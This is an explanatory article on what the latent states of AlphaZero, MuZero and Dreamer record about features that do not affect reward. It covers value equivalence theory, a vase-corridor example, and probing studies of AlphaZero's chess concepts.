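# What AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer agents represent about features that do not affect reward

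## The three agents, and what it means for a feature to be irrelevant to reward

AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer are programs that learn to play games or control simulated bodies by reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. DeepMind built AlphaZero and MuZero, and Danijar Hafner and collaborators at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built the current line of Dreamer agents. Each agent contains neural networks that turn observations into long vectors of numbers, which researchers can examine to find out how much information about the environment they contain. Some researchers study whether the vectors still record features that do not affect reward, and whether the agent could predict how its own actions will change those features.

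The question matters because an agent can foresee a harm that its reward ignores only if it represents the thing harmed. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching a door that has a vase beside it. If the agent's internal vectors contain no information about the vase, it cannot predict that it will break the vase, however far ahead it plans.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The value of a situation under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is at most 1 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The latent state is a vector that summarises the agent's situation, and the encoder is the network that computes it from an observation. A feature is any property of the environment that has a value at each moment, such as the position of a ball or the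 colour of a wall.

### What each agent learns to predict

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero as a single algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes a position and returns two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result z, which counts −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Before each move AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that plays out many hypothetical continuations and concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried. The number of visits to each move yields an improved set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

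loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in the predicted result, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. The last term is weight decay, a small penalty on large parameters.

AlphaZero's search uses rules supplied by the programmers to compute every hypothetical position exactly, so it has the complete board even where the network's inner layers have lost part of it. The network itself never predicts the next position. Studies of AlphaZero's latent state examine the network's inner layers. The chess network studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) has 20 of these layers, and each outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers.

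MuZero does without the supplied rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a dynamics network, which takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. An encoder supplies the starting point from recent observations, and a prediction network reads a policy and a value off any latent state. Applying the dynamics network repeatedly, without new observations, is called unrolling, and MuZero's tree search consists of many such unrollings. For training, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play, unrolls K = 5 steps with the actions that the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what happened:

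loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ℓ(reward) + ℓ(value) + ℓ(policy)] + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the reward received, and the policy target is the output of the search. The value target is the final result in board games, and ten steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of the rest in Atari games. Chess, shogi and Go give no reward before the end, so the loss for these games has no reward term. No term compares the latent state with anything in the environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the latent state does not have to match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. They count this as an advantage because it reduces what the model has to maintain. But unlike AlphaZero, MuZero has only latent states to work with beyond the root of the search tree, so its planning there cannot use anything they leave out.

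Dreamer adds a picture. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the line from a predecessor, PlaNet, to DreamerV4. At its centre is a world model, meaning the learned parts of an agent that predict what follows from its actions. Its latent state has two components, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes as a deterministic recurrent state, which carries information forward in time, and a stochastic state that consists of discrete categorical variables. From the two together, separate networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the observation itself. In one line, with every probability conditional on the latent state,

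loss = −ln p(observation) − ln p(reward) − ln p(continuation) + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_dyn trains the model to predict the stochastic state before the next observation arrives. L_rep instead trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easy to predict. Both measure the divergence between the distribution the model predicted and the one the encoder computes after seeing the observation, and both stop affecting training once that divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Hafner and colleagues introduced this floor to keep the model from learning latent states that are trivial to predict and contain too little information.

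Dreamer's policy and value networks, called the actor and the critic, learn from trajectories that the world model generates, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. When it acts, Dreamer samples an action from the actor and performs no search. The most important loss term here is the one for reconstructing the observation. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a variant of Dreamer without this term, describes it as requiring all information about the observations to pass through the model's hidden state. Experiments are needed to determine how much detail the hidden state keeps.

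| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict | Move probabilities, final result | Reward, value and policy at each unrolled step | Observation, reward, continuation, next latent state; actor and critic learn policy and value |
| Source of future states | The rules of the game | Dynamics network | World model |
| Use of future states | Search before each move | Search before each move | Practice for actor and critic during training |
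| Loss term that penalises losing a visible detail with no bearing on reward | None | None | Reconstruction |

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges world models along a spectrum from reconstructing pixels to keeping only what the task needs, and places MuZero towards the task-only end. Kim judges a latent state by whether it preserves what its role requires, not by its position on the spectrum, and argues that extra detail can be harmful when capacity is limited. This is hard to dispute for an agent whose only role is to collect reward, but it doesn't tell us what information such an agent discards.

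### Three kinds of unrewarded feature

AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, so it receives nothing for capturing a queen. Nearly everything else that chess players talk about is also unrewarded in the literal sense. Capturing a queen still changes the odds of winning, which makes it an unrewarded but useful feature, meaning one that earns no reward itself but helps to predict or obtain it. The concepts that McGrath and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero, such as mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns, are also features of this kind. Each affects who will win, so training on AlphaZero's loss directly encourages the network to compute it.

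A feature is reward-irrelevant if any two states that differ only in that feature give the same expected future rewards for every sequence of actions. A distractor is a reward-irrelevant feature that the agent cannot influence, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot, and a side-effect feature is one that the agent's actions can change, such as whether a vase is broken.

The same feature can belong to different categories in different tasks. If shards on the floor slow the agent down, the state of the vase is unrewarded but useful. If the designers subtract a point for breaking the vase, its state is a rewarded feature. The colour of a wall is a distractor in an open arena but a landmark in a maze. Classifying a feature therefore requires knowing the environment's dynamics and the full reward function.

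Chess has few reward-irrelevant features, because almost everything on the board can affect the result. The closest example in AlphaZero's input is the total move counter. No rule of chess depends on it (the fifty-move rule has its own counter), but the self-play games in the study by McGrath and colleagues stopped at 512 half-moves, so the counter is slightly relevant near that limit. Most published probes of game-playing agents test features that are unrewarded but useful, largely because those are the features that the games contain and that human players have names for. A high score on such a probe is weak evidence about whether an agent would represent an irrelevant object such as a vase, because the training that taught the network about threats gave it no reason to learn about vases.

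### Value equivalence and the vase corridor

How much a model can leave out without any loss of reward is a question with an exact answer. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as a reward function together with the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Planning methods use such a model through the Bellman operator, which takes a function v on states and looks one step ahead under a policy π:

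Tπ[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here a is the action that π selects in state s, and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if their Bellman operators give identical results for every policy and function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies.

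A small example shows what a short list lets through. A corridor has five squares in a row. The goal is on square 5, where the agent's next action earns 1 and ends the episode; nothing else earns anything, and the discount is 0.9. Beside square 3 stands a vase, intact or broken. From square 3 the agent can step right in two ways, each of which takes one move: a straight step knocks the vase over and a careful step leaves it standing. Five squares and two conditions of the vase make ten true states. For an agent that always steps straight towards the goal, their values are:

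| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Vase broken | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The ten states have only five distinct values. Suppose we train this agent with a MuZero-style loss, ignoring weight decay. An encoder that maps both versions of each square to the same latent state, giving five latent states in all, allows perfect predictions of reward, value and policy at every unrolled step, so the loss is zero. An encoder with ten latent states, which keeps the vase, also allows zero loss. The loss can even be zero if the encoder records the vase correctly but the dynamics network mispredicts it, for example by leaving the vase whole after a straight step or mending a broken one. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether the agent represents the vase or, if it does, whether it correctly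 predicts what happens to it.

*Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 sequel by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, gives the general result. Proper value equivalence restricts the test to functions that are the true value function of some policy. Suppose the state factors into two parts, x and y, and the values of all the policies under consideration depend only on x. In the corridor, x is the square and y is the vase. The paper shows that the set of properly equivalent models is then strictly larger than the set that passes the original test with all functions, and that a model can give y any dynamics without affecting planning.

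Let u equal 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. For a straight step from square 3 with the vase intact, the true Bellman operator applied to u gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a model in which the vase survives gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The faulty model would therefore fail if u were on the list of test functions. But u is not the value function of the straight-stepping agent, and a loss built from rewards and values will never add it to the list.

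The factoring condition lets a model forget the vase only for policies that ignore it. A policy that turned back at the sight of a broken vase would collect less reward when the vase was broken, so its values would depend on y, and a model that had to predict those values correctly would have to track the vase. Likewise, if the agent's own choice between the straight and the careful step came to depend on whether the vase was standing, even by accident, MuZero's policy term would favor a latent state that encodes whether the vase is standing.

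This theory describes the real MuZero closely but not exactly. Grimm and colleagues show in the sequel that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence with respect to the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the agent's training data. Their derivation uses squared errors, leaves out the policy term and assumes some smoothness, and they acknowledge that it omits many details. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) connects the idea to the older theory of state abstraction, in which a properly value-equivalent model corresponds to grouping states whose action values agree for the policies in question. In the corridor, the two versions of each square would be grouped together.

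Since the loss is indifferent between five latent states and ten, other influences decide.

Limited capacity gives an agent a reason to discard features that do not affect reward. Grimm and colleagues based their case for value equivalence on this, arguing that an agent with limited representational resources should use them for what planning needs, and He and colleagues likewise describe encoding task-irrelevant information as a waste of those resources. How much the limit matters depends on the feature. MuZero's encoder for Atari compresses 96 × 96 × 128 input numbers into 6 × 6 × 256, a reduction by a factor of 128, but that still leaves 9,216 numbers. An elaborate background video would compete for that space, but a single fact such as the state of a vase hardly would, so capacity alone seems unlikely to remove it.

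Weight decay also tends, weakly, to remove information about the vase. If some parameters encode only the vase, shrinking them reduces the weight penalty without making any other term of the loss worse. Parameters that encode both the vase and the agent's position remain.

The architecture pushes towards keeping. AlphaZero's network consists mostly of residual blocks, each of which copies its input forward, adds a correction and sets negative results to zero. McGrath and colleagues write this as

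zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + g(zˡ⁻¹))

where zˡ stands for the activations after layer l. A feature that is plain in the input can travel through many such blocks simply because training never overwrote it. MuZero's encoder and dynamics network have the same design with 16 blocks each, so five unrolled steps put the latent state through 80 more. A vase that survives by copying alone would also survive as a copy: the latent state would go on showing it intact after the straight step that broke it.

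### Probes, decoders and other instruments

Researchers usually look for a feature in a latent state with a probe, a small model that they train afterwards, with the agent's own network fixed, to predict the feature from that state. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, feature ≈ wᵀs + b, where s is the latent state. McGrath and colleagues fitted theirs on up to 100,000 chess positions, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, and scored them on positions not used for fitting. For features measured on a scale, the common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. For yes-or-no features, the score is usually the proportion correct, which is misleading when one answer is common. If the vase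 is intact in 95% of the test states, a probe that always answers "intact" is right 95% of the time. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

A good probe score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network computed it, so probes need baselines.

- **Raw input.** The same kind of probe reads the feature directly from the observation. If it does as well there, the network has added nothing.
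- **An untrained network.** A network with random parameters also transforms its input, and McGrath and colleagues point out that it substantially increases the number of dimensions available to a probe. In their chess network 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 inputs become 16,384 activations per layer. Some features become easier to read for that reason alone.
- **Random targets.** Researchers ask the probe to predict random numbers. If it succeeds on fresh data, something is wrong with the test.

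The comparison with raw input is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, computation can destroy information about the input but cannot create any. A later layer can still make the information more accessible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an image with scrambled or encrypted pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is far harder to understand.

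These baselines mean something different when the feature is irrelevant to reward. For a useful feature, a trained network that beats the raw input indicates learning. But a vase may be plainly visible in the observation, so the raw input can score perfectly, and the question is whether training has removed information about the vase. The untrained network is then the more informative comparison. If the trained network scores clearly lower, training has made that information harder to extract, while a similar score is consistent with passive copying.

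Probe results can also mislead when a feature correlates with something else that the latent state records. In the corridor, this correlation can be perfect. If every episode begins on square 1 with the vase intact, and the agent always steps straight ahead, then the vase is always intact on squares 1 to 3 and broken on squares 4 and 5. A probe could therefore predict the vase's condition with perfect accuracy from a latent state that records only the square. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on states in which the square and the vase's condition vary independently, such as square 2 with a broken vase, but the agent's own play may never produce such states.

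A decoder turns a latent state back into an observation, such as an image or a board. Dreamer includes one, and researchers can train one separately for MuZero and similar agents. Unlike a probe, a decoder doesn't require researchers to choose a feature in advance. They can look at the decoded image and see whether the vase is in it. But a powerful decoder can add a vase because similar rooms usually contain one, and a weak decoder can leave out a vase that the latent state records. Comparing decoded images of states that differ only in the vase guards against the first error.

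Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a collection of latent states varies most, and projects the states onto two or three of these directions for plotting. It is good at showing whether unrolled latent states stay near those that the encoder computes from real observations. It does not show what the directions represent, and it can miss small features because a single on/off fact may account for too little of the variance to appear in the plot.

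All these methods establish only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge about their own probes. Kim calls it a standard mistake to treat the results of representation probes as evidence about planning. Interventions provide causal evidence. Researchers alter the latent state, for instance by shifting it along the direction a probe found, and run the rest of the network. If the agent's moves change in the expected way, the network uses the feature.

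That experiment needs redesigning for a reward-irrelevant feature, because it can't distinguish an agent that represents the vase perfectly but pursues only the goal from an agent that doesn't represent the vase at all. Both should choose the same moves after someone tries to edit the vase in their latent states. A more informative experiment would test the model's prediction of the vase. The experimenter would start from a latent state that shows the vase intact, unroll a straight step and a careful step, and decode both results.

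## AlphaZero chess: probing for concepts that humans defined

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself, so nothing in its training required it to share human ideas about the game. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found many such ideas in its latent state, in a study first posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and one, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. Their measurements give detailed evidence of how a network represents features that help it win, but much less evidence about features that don't affect the result, though a few measurements come close to testing these.

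McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's chess network from random parameters for 1 million steps and saved copies along the way. Each step adjusted the parameters on 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. A position passes through the network's 20 residual blocks, and two small output networks then compute the move probabilities and the value from block 20 alone, so information lost by that block cannot affect either output. The researchers examined only this network, not the tree search.

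In their study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written scoring rules. Stockfish adds up sub-scores for material (the pieces each side has), mobility (the squares they attack), king safety, threats, pawn structure and other features. Each sub-score has separate versions for one side and for the difference between the sides, and for the middle game, the endgame and a weighted mixture of the two. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves. These are mostly counts and yes-or-no questions, such as how many isolated pawns a side has or whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces.

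They fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and saved network. If zᵈ stands for the activations of block d and c for the concept, each probe's weights w minimise

Σ (wᵀzᵈ + b − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where the sums run over positions and weights respectively. The second term makes the probe sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, and λ controls how sparse. For yes-or-no concepts the weighted sum passes through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability.

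McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, they fitted the probes for graded concepts on 100,000 positions and used two further sets of 30,000 for tuning and scoring. Some yes-or-no concepts are rare, so balancing the yes and no examples left as few as 50,363 positions for fitting. Using human games let them test every saved network on the same positions. With self-play games, a change in a probe's score might have reflected a change in the positions AlphaZero was reaching.

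For each concept, the researchers drew a "what-when-where plot", a surface whose height is the probe's score and whose horizontal axes are training step and depth in the network. The score is R² for graded concepts and twice the proportion correct minus 1 for yes-or-no concepts, so guessing gives 0 in both cases. The edges at depth 0 (the raw input) and step 0 (the untrained network) serve as baselines.

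The remaining control replaced the concept with random values, and the probes scored zero at every depth and training step, as expected. But random values are not a property of the board, and the network never receives them. A control for irrelevance would need a target like the vase in the corridor, which the agent can see but which does not affect reward, so training has no reason to retain it.

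### What becomes readable, and when

Stockfish's total score is hard to predict because it combines all its sub-scores, and McGrath and colleagues found that probes could hardly predict it early in training. The probes' scores began to rise after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards their R² was above 0.75 after 10 blocks. Improvement levelled off at 128,000 steps. Probes began to predict many other concepts at about 32,000 steps.

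| Concept | Meaning | Probe scores in trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | R² above 0.75 after 10 blocks |
| Check; queen capture | The playing side is in check; it can take the opponent's queen | Rise over the early blocks |
| Mate threat | The opponent could give checkmate at once if it had the move | Rise through the whole network |
| Threats score | Stockfish's rating of attacks on pieces | Peak early, then fall sharply |
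| Imbalance score | Stockfish's rating of piece combinations, such as a pair of bishops | Peak early, then fall sharply |
| Middle-game material score | Stockfish's rating of the pieces on the board, with adjustments for position | Peak early, then fall sharply |
| Simple material, one side | Pawns count 1, knights and bishops 3, rooks 5, queens 9 | High at every block and in the raw input |
| Simple material, difference | One side's total minus the other's | Rise with depth |
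| Pawns on the bishop's colour | For a side with one bishop, its pawns on squares of that bishop's colour | Low even at their peak |

In trained networks, probe scores typically rise over the first blocks and level off after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has computed the concepts on their list by then, and that later blocks either select moves or compute features that aren't on it. They also used matrix factorisation to look for patterns without naming them first, but left most of the patterns in the later blocks unexplained. The probes therefore explain more of the first half of the network than of the second.

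Mate threats are an exception, since they become easier to read all the way through the network. Recognising one requires working out what the opponent could do next, so the researchers take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. Training encouraged this because the training loss makes the network imitate the moves that the search prefers, and a search that finds a mate will avoid it. The network therefore represents a consequence of possible actions in a case where overlooking it loses the game.

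McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run and found the same patterns. AlphaZero's network is not public, but *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that trains networks in AlphaZero's style. Hammersborg and Strümke probed 12 saved copies of a 20-block network for eight concepts and a set of random labels. Their curves closely resembled those for AlphaZero. Check became readable earliest in training, followed soon after by threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns were more readable in the earlier blocks.

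### Errors that follow a pattern

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 after 1 million training steps. They took the top 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

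They attribute the errors to how the two programs search. Stockfish looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring rules don't need to account for an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, and its network then has to evaluate a position with one queen captured and the other about to be. The probe had apparently learned the network's assessment of that capture along with everything that resembles Stockfish's score.

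A probe can thus respond to a related feature that the network represents strongly and still score well on average. This probe's R² was high, and only the outliers showed that it was responding to a different feature. The risk is greater for a feature that does not affect reward, because training encourages the network to represent the feature's useful correlates, such as the agent's position in the vase corridor, but not the feature itself.

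### Which concepts go with AlphaZero's evaluation

A readable concept need not have any bearing on the network's output. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted a second type of model, which predicts AlphaZero's value output v from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The concepts c₁, c₂ and so on come from the board, not from the latent state. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Each weight measures how strongly the value varies with one concept when the others are held fixed. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions for each saved network.

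The first regression used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights, divided by the weight of a pawn, were close to the piece values that beginners learn. The next regression used six Stockfish sub-scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. No weight differed significantly from zero in the untrained network. The weights for material and space (the safe squares a side has in the centre) became significant at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, at about the time when probes began to find these concepts in the latent state. The weight for imbalance was very small at 32,000 steps and soon returned to roughly zero.

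Kramnik's impressions fit this order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between copies of AlphaZero saved at different training steps. The copy from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the copy from 32,000 steps. He thought the copy from 64,000 steps was better mainly at evaluating king safety.

These results are correlational, since nobody altered a concept inside the network to see whether the value changed. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of the board game Hex, went further, pairing similar probes with tests of the agent's behaviour. The value regression also gives a rough measure of how much each concept matters to AlphaZero, which can be compared with how long the concept stays readable.

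### The concepts that fade

In a well-trained network, threats, imbalance and the middle-game material score become easier for a probe to recover over the early blocks, then much harder in later ones. Imbalance cannot be recovered from block 20 at all. These declines are the study's strongest evidence that a network discards information. Residual blocks copy their input forward, so a falling probe score means that later blocks have overwritten or obscured the activations the earlier probe relied on.

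McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for why a weighted sum can no longer recover a concept. The network may have used the concept in a computation and then discarded it, or it may still store the concept in a nonlinear form. They think these concepts are probably intermediate results, which help later blocks but do not feed directly into the move probabilities or the value.

Imbalance is the best candidate for a feature that the network drops because it does not matter. Its weight in the value regression is about zero, and it cannot be read from the last block. But its probe score peaks partway through the network, which suggests that the network has some use for it, although the peak could be a by-product of counting pieces for other purposes. The near-zero weight shows only that imbalance adds little to the regression once material, mobility and the other concepts are included,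 so an imbalance such as a pair of bishops can still affect who wins.

The other two concepts, threats and material, are evidence against reading the fall as a sign of irrelevance. Both have a clear weight in the value regression, yet both become less readable. The evidence from material is less direct, because the regression used the version that Stockfish weights by game phase, while the falling curve is for the middle-game version. If AlphaZero's evaluation follows two of the three concepts that become less readable, then loss of readability is a poor guide to which concepts are unimportant to the network.

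Stockfish's definitions may also fit AlphaZero's concepts less well as AlphaZero improves. The probes test for threats as Stockfish scores them, and McGrath and colleagues observe that as AlphaZero gets stronger, its representation matches this score more closely at first and then less closely. The later blocks may contain a better assessment of threats that no longer agrees with Stockfish's. The same could be true of imbalance, which earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games suggested it treats differently from Stockfish.

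A more flexible probe on block 20 would help to decide between these explanations, but it might learn some chess itself, which the researchers tried to prevent by keeping their probes simple. If block 20 still encodes the positions of the pieces, a powerful probe could work out the threats from them. Its success might then show only that the positions are still encoded, not that the network has kept its own calculation of threats. Running the same probe on the raw board would show how much it can compute without the network.

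### Features that matter little, and scores that mislead

A probe can recover some concepts, such as one side's simple material total, from the raw input and from every block at every stage of training, even in the untrained network. The input has a separate 8 × 8 grid for each type of piece, so the total is a weighted sum of input numbers, which the residual blocks carry forward. This confirms that information can pass through 20 blocks without being learned. It does not show that an irrelevant feature would survive training, because the number of pieces strongly affects the result and training should therefore favor preserving it.

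The difference between the two sides' totals is also a weighted sum of input numbers, but McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could predict it only after AlphaZero had trained, and better in the later blocks. They attribute this to sparsity, which limits the probe to a small part of its input. The limit probably hurts predictions of the difference much more than predictions of the totals because both sides lose pieces as a game goes on. A probe can therefore estimate either total from a few inputs that indicate the stage of the game, but those inputs are not enough to determine which side is ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each total has a standard deviation of 8 and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The R² for each total is then 1 − 4/64 = 0.94. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3 and the errors are independent, subtracting one estimate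 from the other gives an error variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and an R² of only 1 − 8/9 = 0.11.

So a sparse probe can score badly on information that is certainly present and that a weighted sum alone could extract. Researchers have to rule out this possibility before concluding from a low score that an agent has discarded a feature.

Most of the concepts that the probes could not read well concern pawns, and a few concepts on the full list score near zero throughout. Several of the pawn concepts have little bearing on most games. For instance, the number of pawns on the colour of a side's only bishop rarely decides anything before the endgame. The low scores do not establish that AlphaZero neglects such minor features, because the sparsity of the probes probably explains part of the poor result. The researchers point out that there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a sparse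 probe has too few weights to cover them. The bishop concept is also hard to probe because which pawns count depends on the colour of the bishop's square, and a weighted sum of the board cannot make one piece's contribution depend on another's position. A low score in the later blocks therefore doesn't show whether the network never computed the count or computed it in a form that a sparse probe cannot read. In either case, the latent state may still record where the pawns and the bishop stand.

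McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with features that can appear in many places. For example, a network might have 64 activations, one for each square, that are each active when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. The network would have the complete information, but a sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest. The same difficulty would arise with a vase that might stand anywhere in a house, but not with one that always stands beside square 3.

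Complex concepts cause a different problem. Stockfish's threats score combines whether threats exist with a weighting by seriousness, so a probe may fail to predict the score only because it fails to capture the weighting. The researchers could predict several specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, much more accurately than the overall score. A side-effect feature such as "the room is in good order" would raise the same problem, so it would be safer to probe for the individual objects.

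### The inputs that nobody probed

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero, notes that the earlier probing was largely restricted to concepts people already had and did not consider search or sequences of moves. Nearly all of those concepts are relevant to winning, and the network's input contains better candidates for a feature that does not affect reward.

Once the pieces are in place, whether the player to move is called White or Black should not affect the result, because the rules treat the two colours alike apart from who starts. AlphaZero's network also receives every position from the point of view of the player to move. Hammersborg and Strümke nevertheless list colour among the network's inputs, along with the total number of turns, which matters only near the limit on game length.

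The preceding positions are another candidate. The network receives the current position together with the seven before it. Hammersborg and Strümke remark that the current position contains everything needed to evaluate it, which is true except for the rule that a repeated position can lead to a draw. But they note that McGrath and colleagues report better performance when the earlier positions are included. It may be easier for a network to use a hint in the recent moves than to work out the same thing from the board. The history is therefore useful in practice, even though it is unrewarded and, repetitions aside, redundant. Hammersborg and Strümke also observe that the network might evaluate the same position differently depending on how the game reached it.

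The study's concept lists do not include the colour of the player to move, the total number of turns, or any concept that refers to an earlier position. There are therefore no curves for the inputs that would have tested irrelevance most directly, although the experiment would be simple. A probe for the player's colour must score perfectly on the raw input, which encodes it explicitly. If the score stayed high in the untrained network but fell in the later blocks as training went on, that would be good evidence that training removes irrelevant information. Even then, the score might not fall to zero, because White moves first and is often slightly further developed, so the position itself gives some indication of the player's colour.

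Individual pieces could serve the same purpose, since a piece that decides one position may have no influence on another. Hammersborg and Strümke trained a copy of a chess network to reproduce the original's move probabilities while a second network hid as much of the board as it could. In most of the chess puzzles they show, the visible information was what a player would need to find the solution. In one puzzle, however, the second network hid the king that had to be checkmated. The copy could probably guess the king's position because kings often stand on that square, and the king received more importance when the researchers moved it to an unusual square. They also warn that this kind of training may lead the networks to disguise information instead of removing it. Despite these limitations, the method could identify pieces that are nearly irrelevant in a given position, and probes could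 then test whether block 20 of the original network still records where they are.

Such experiments would need several training runs. The concept plots came out much the same in both runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, as one would expect for features that help to win. But their results on opening moves show that runs can diverge when a choice barely affects reward. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies on the third move about equally good: moving a knight to f6 and advancing a pawn to a6. Of four fully trained networks, two strongly preferred the knight move (92.8% and 88.9%, against 2.0% and 4.6% for the pawn move), and two strongly preferred the pawn move (89.2% and 85.8%, against 5.5% and 7.7% for the knight move). These are choices of move and not of what to represent, but the loss also gives no reason to keep or drop an irrelevant feature,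 so whether one network keeps it may reveal little about whether another will.

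## AlphaZero and similar networks: concepts extracted from the network, and tests of whether they are used

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined, and nearly all the concepts researchers have defined for AlphaZero are useful for winning. Other methods first find patterns in the network's activations or in its search, and researchers name them afterwards. These methods could find features that no chess player would think to ask about, including ones that don't affect the result of the game. Whether they do depends on how each method selects the patterns it keeps.

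### Patterns in the activations

McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding together a small set of recurring patterns. At each block of AlphaZero's chess network, every one of the 64 squares has 256 activations, none of them negative. The researchers stacked the squares of 10,000 positions into a table Z with 640,000 rows and 256 columns, and looked for two smaller tables that minimise

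‖Z − ΩF‖², with every entry of Ω and F at least 0

F contains 36 patterns of 256 numbers each. For each square, Ω contains one weight per pattern, which gives the pattern's strength there. The researchers could therefore draw each pattern's weights as a shaded map over the board and try to recognise the pattern by eye.

The 20 blocks gave 720 patterns, some of which were legible. One pattern in the first block marks diagonal moves, but only those of up to three squares towards the upper right. The full calculation takes several blocks because each convolution combines only neighbouring squares. A pattern in the third block tracks the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen. McGrath and colleagues caution that even a convincing interpretation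 needs a quantitative check, ideally one that alters the input.

Factorisation favours patterns that account for a large share of the activations, whether or not they affect the result, so it is one of the few methods applied to AlphaZero that could reveal a reward-irrelevant feature. But it approximates 256 numbers with 36 patterns, and a weak feature would probably be lost in the approximation error. Some of the unexplained patterns in the later blocks could be reward-irrelevant. A simple first check would be to correlate their weights with inputs such as the move counter.

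McGrath and colleagues also measured how each activation varies with each input number, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation aligned with the central square e4 responds to opposing pawns in the centre from the first block to the last. Another on the same square responds at first to an opposing bishop, and by the last block to a knight that attacks e4. The network therefore carries some information forward and replaces other information. The researchers explain the first by the need to assign probability to legal moves, which requires piece positions until the end. Their figures show only the inputs for pieces. The same calculation would also work for the player's colour and the move counter, to which that explanation does not apply.

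### Concepts from the search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps to solve a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a vector v, a direction in the latent state, and assume that the concept becomes more present as the latent state moves in that direction.

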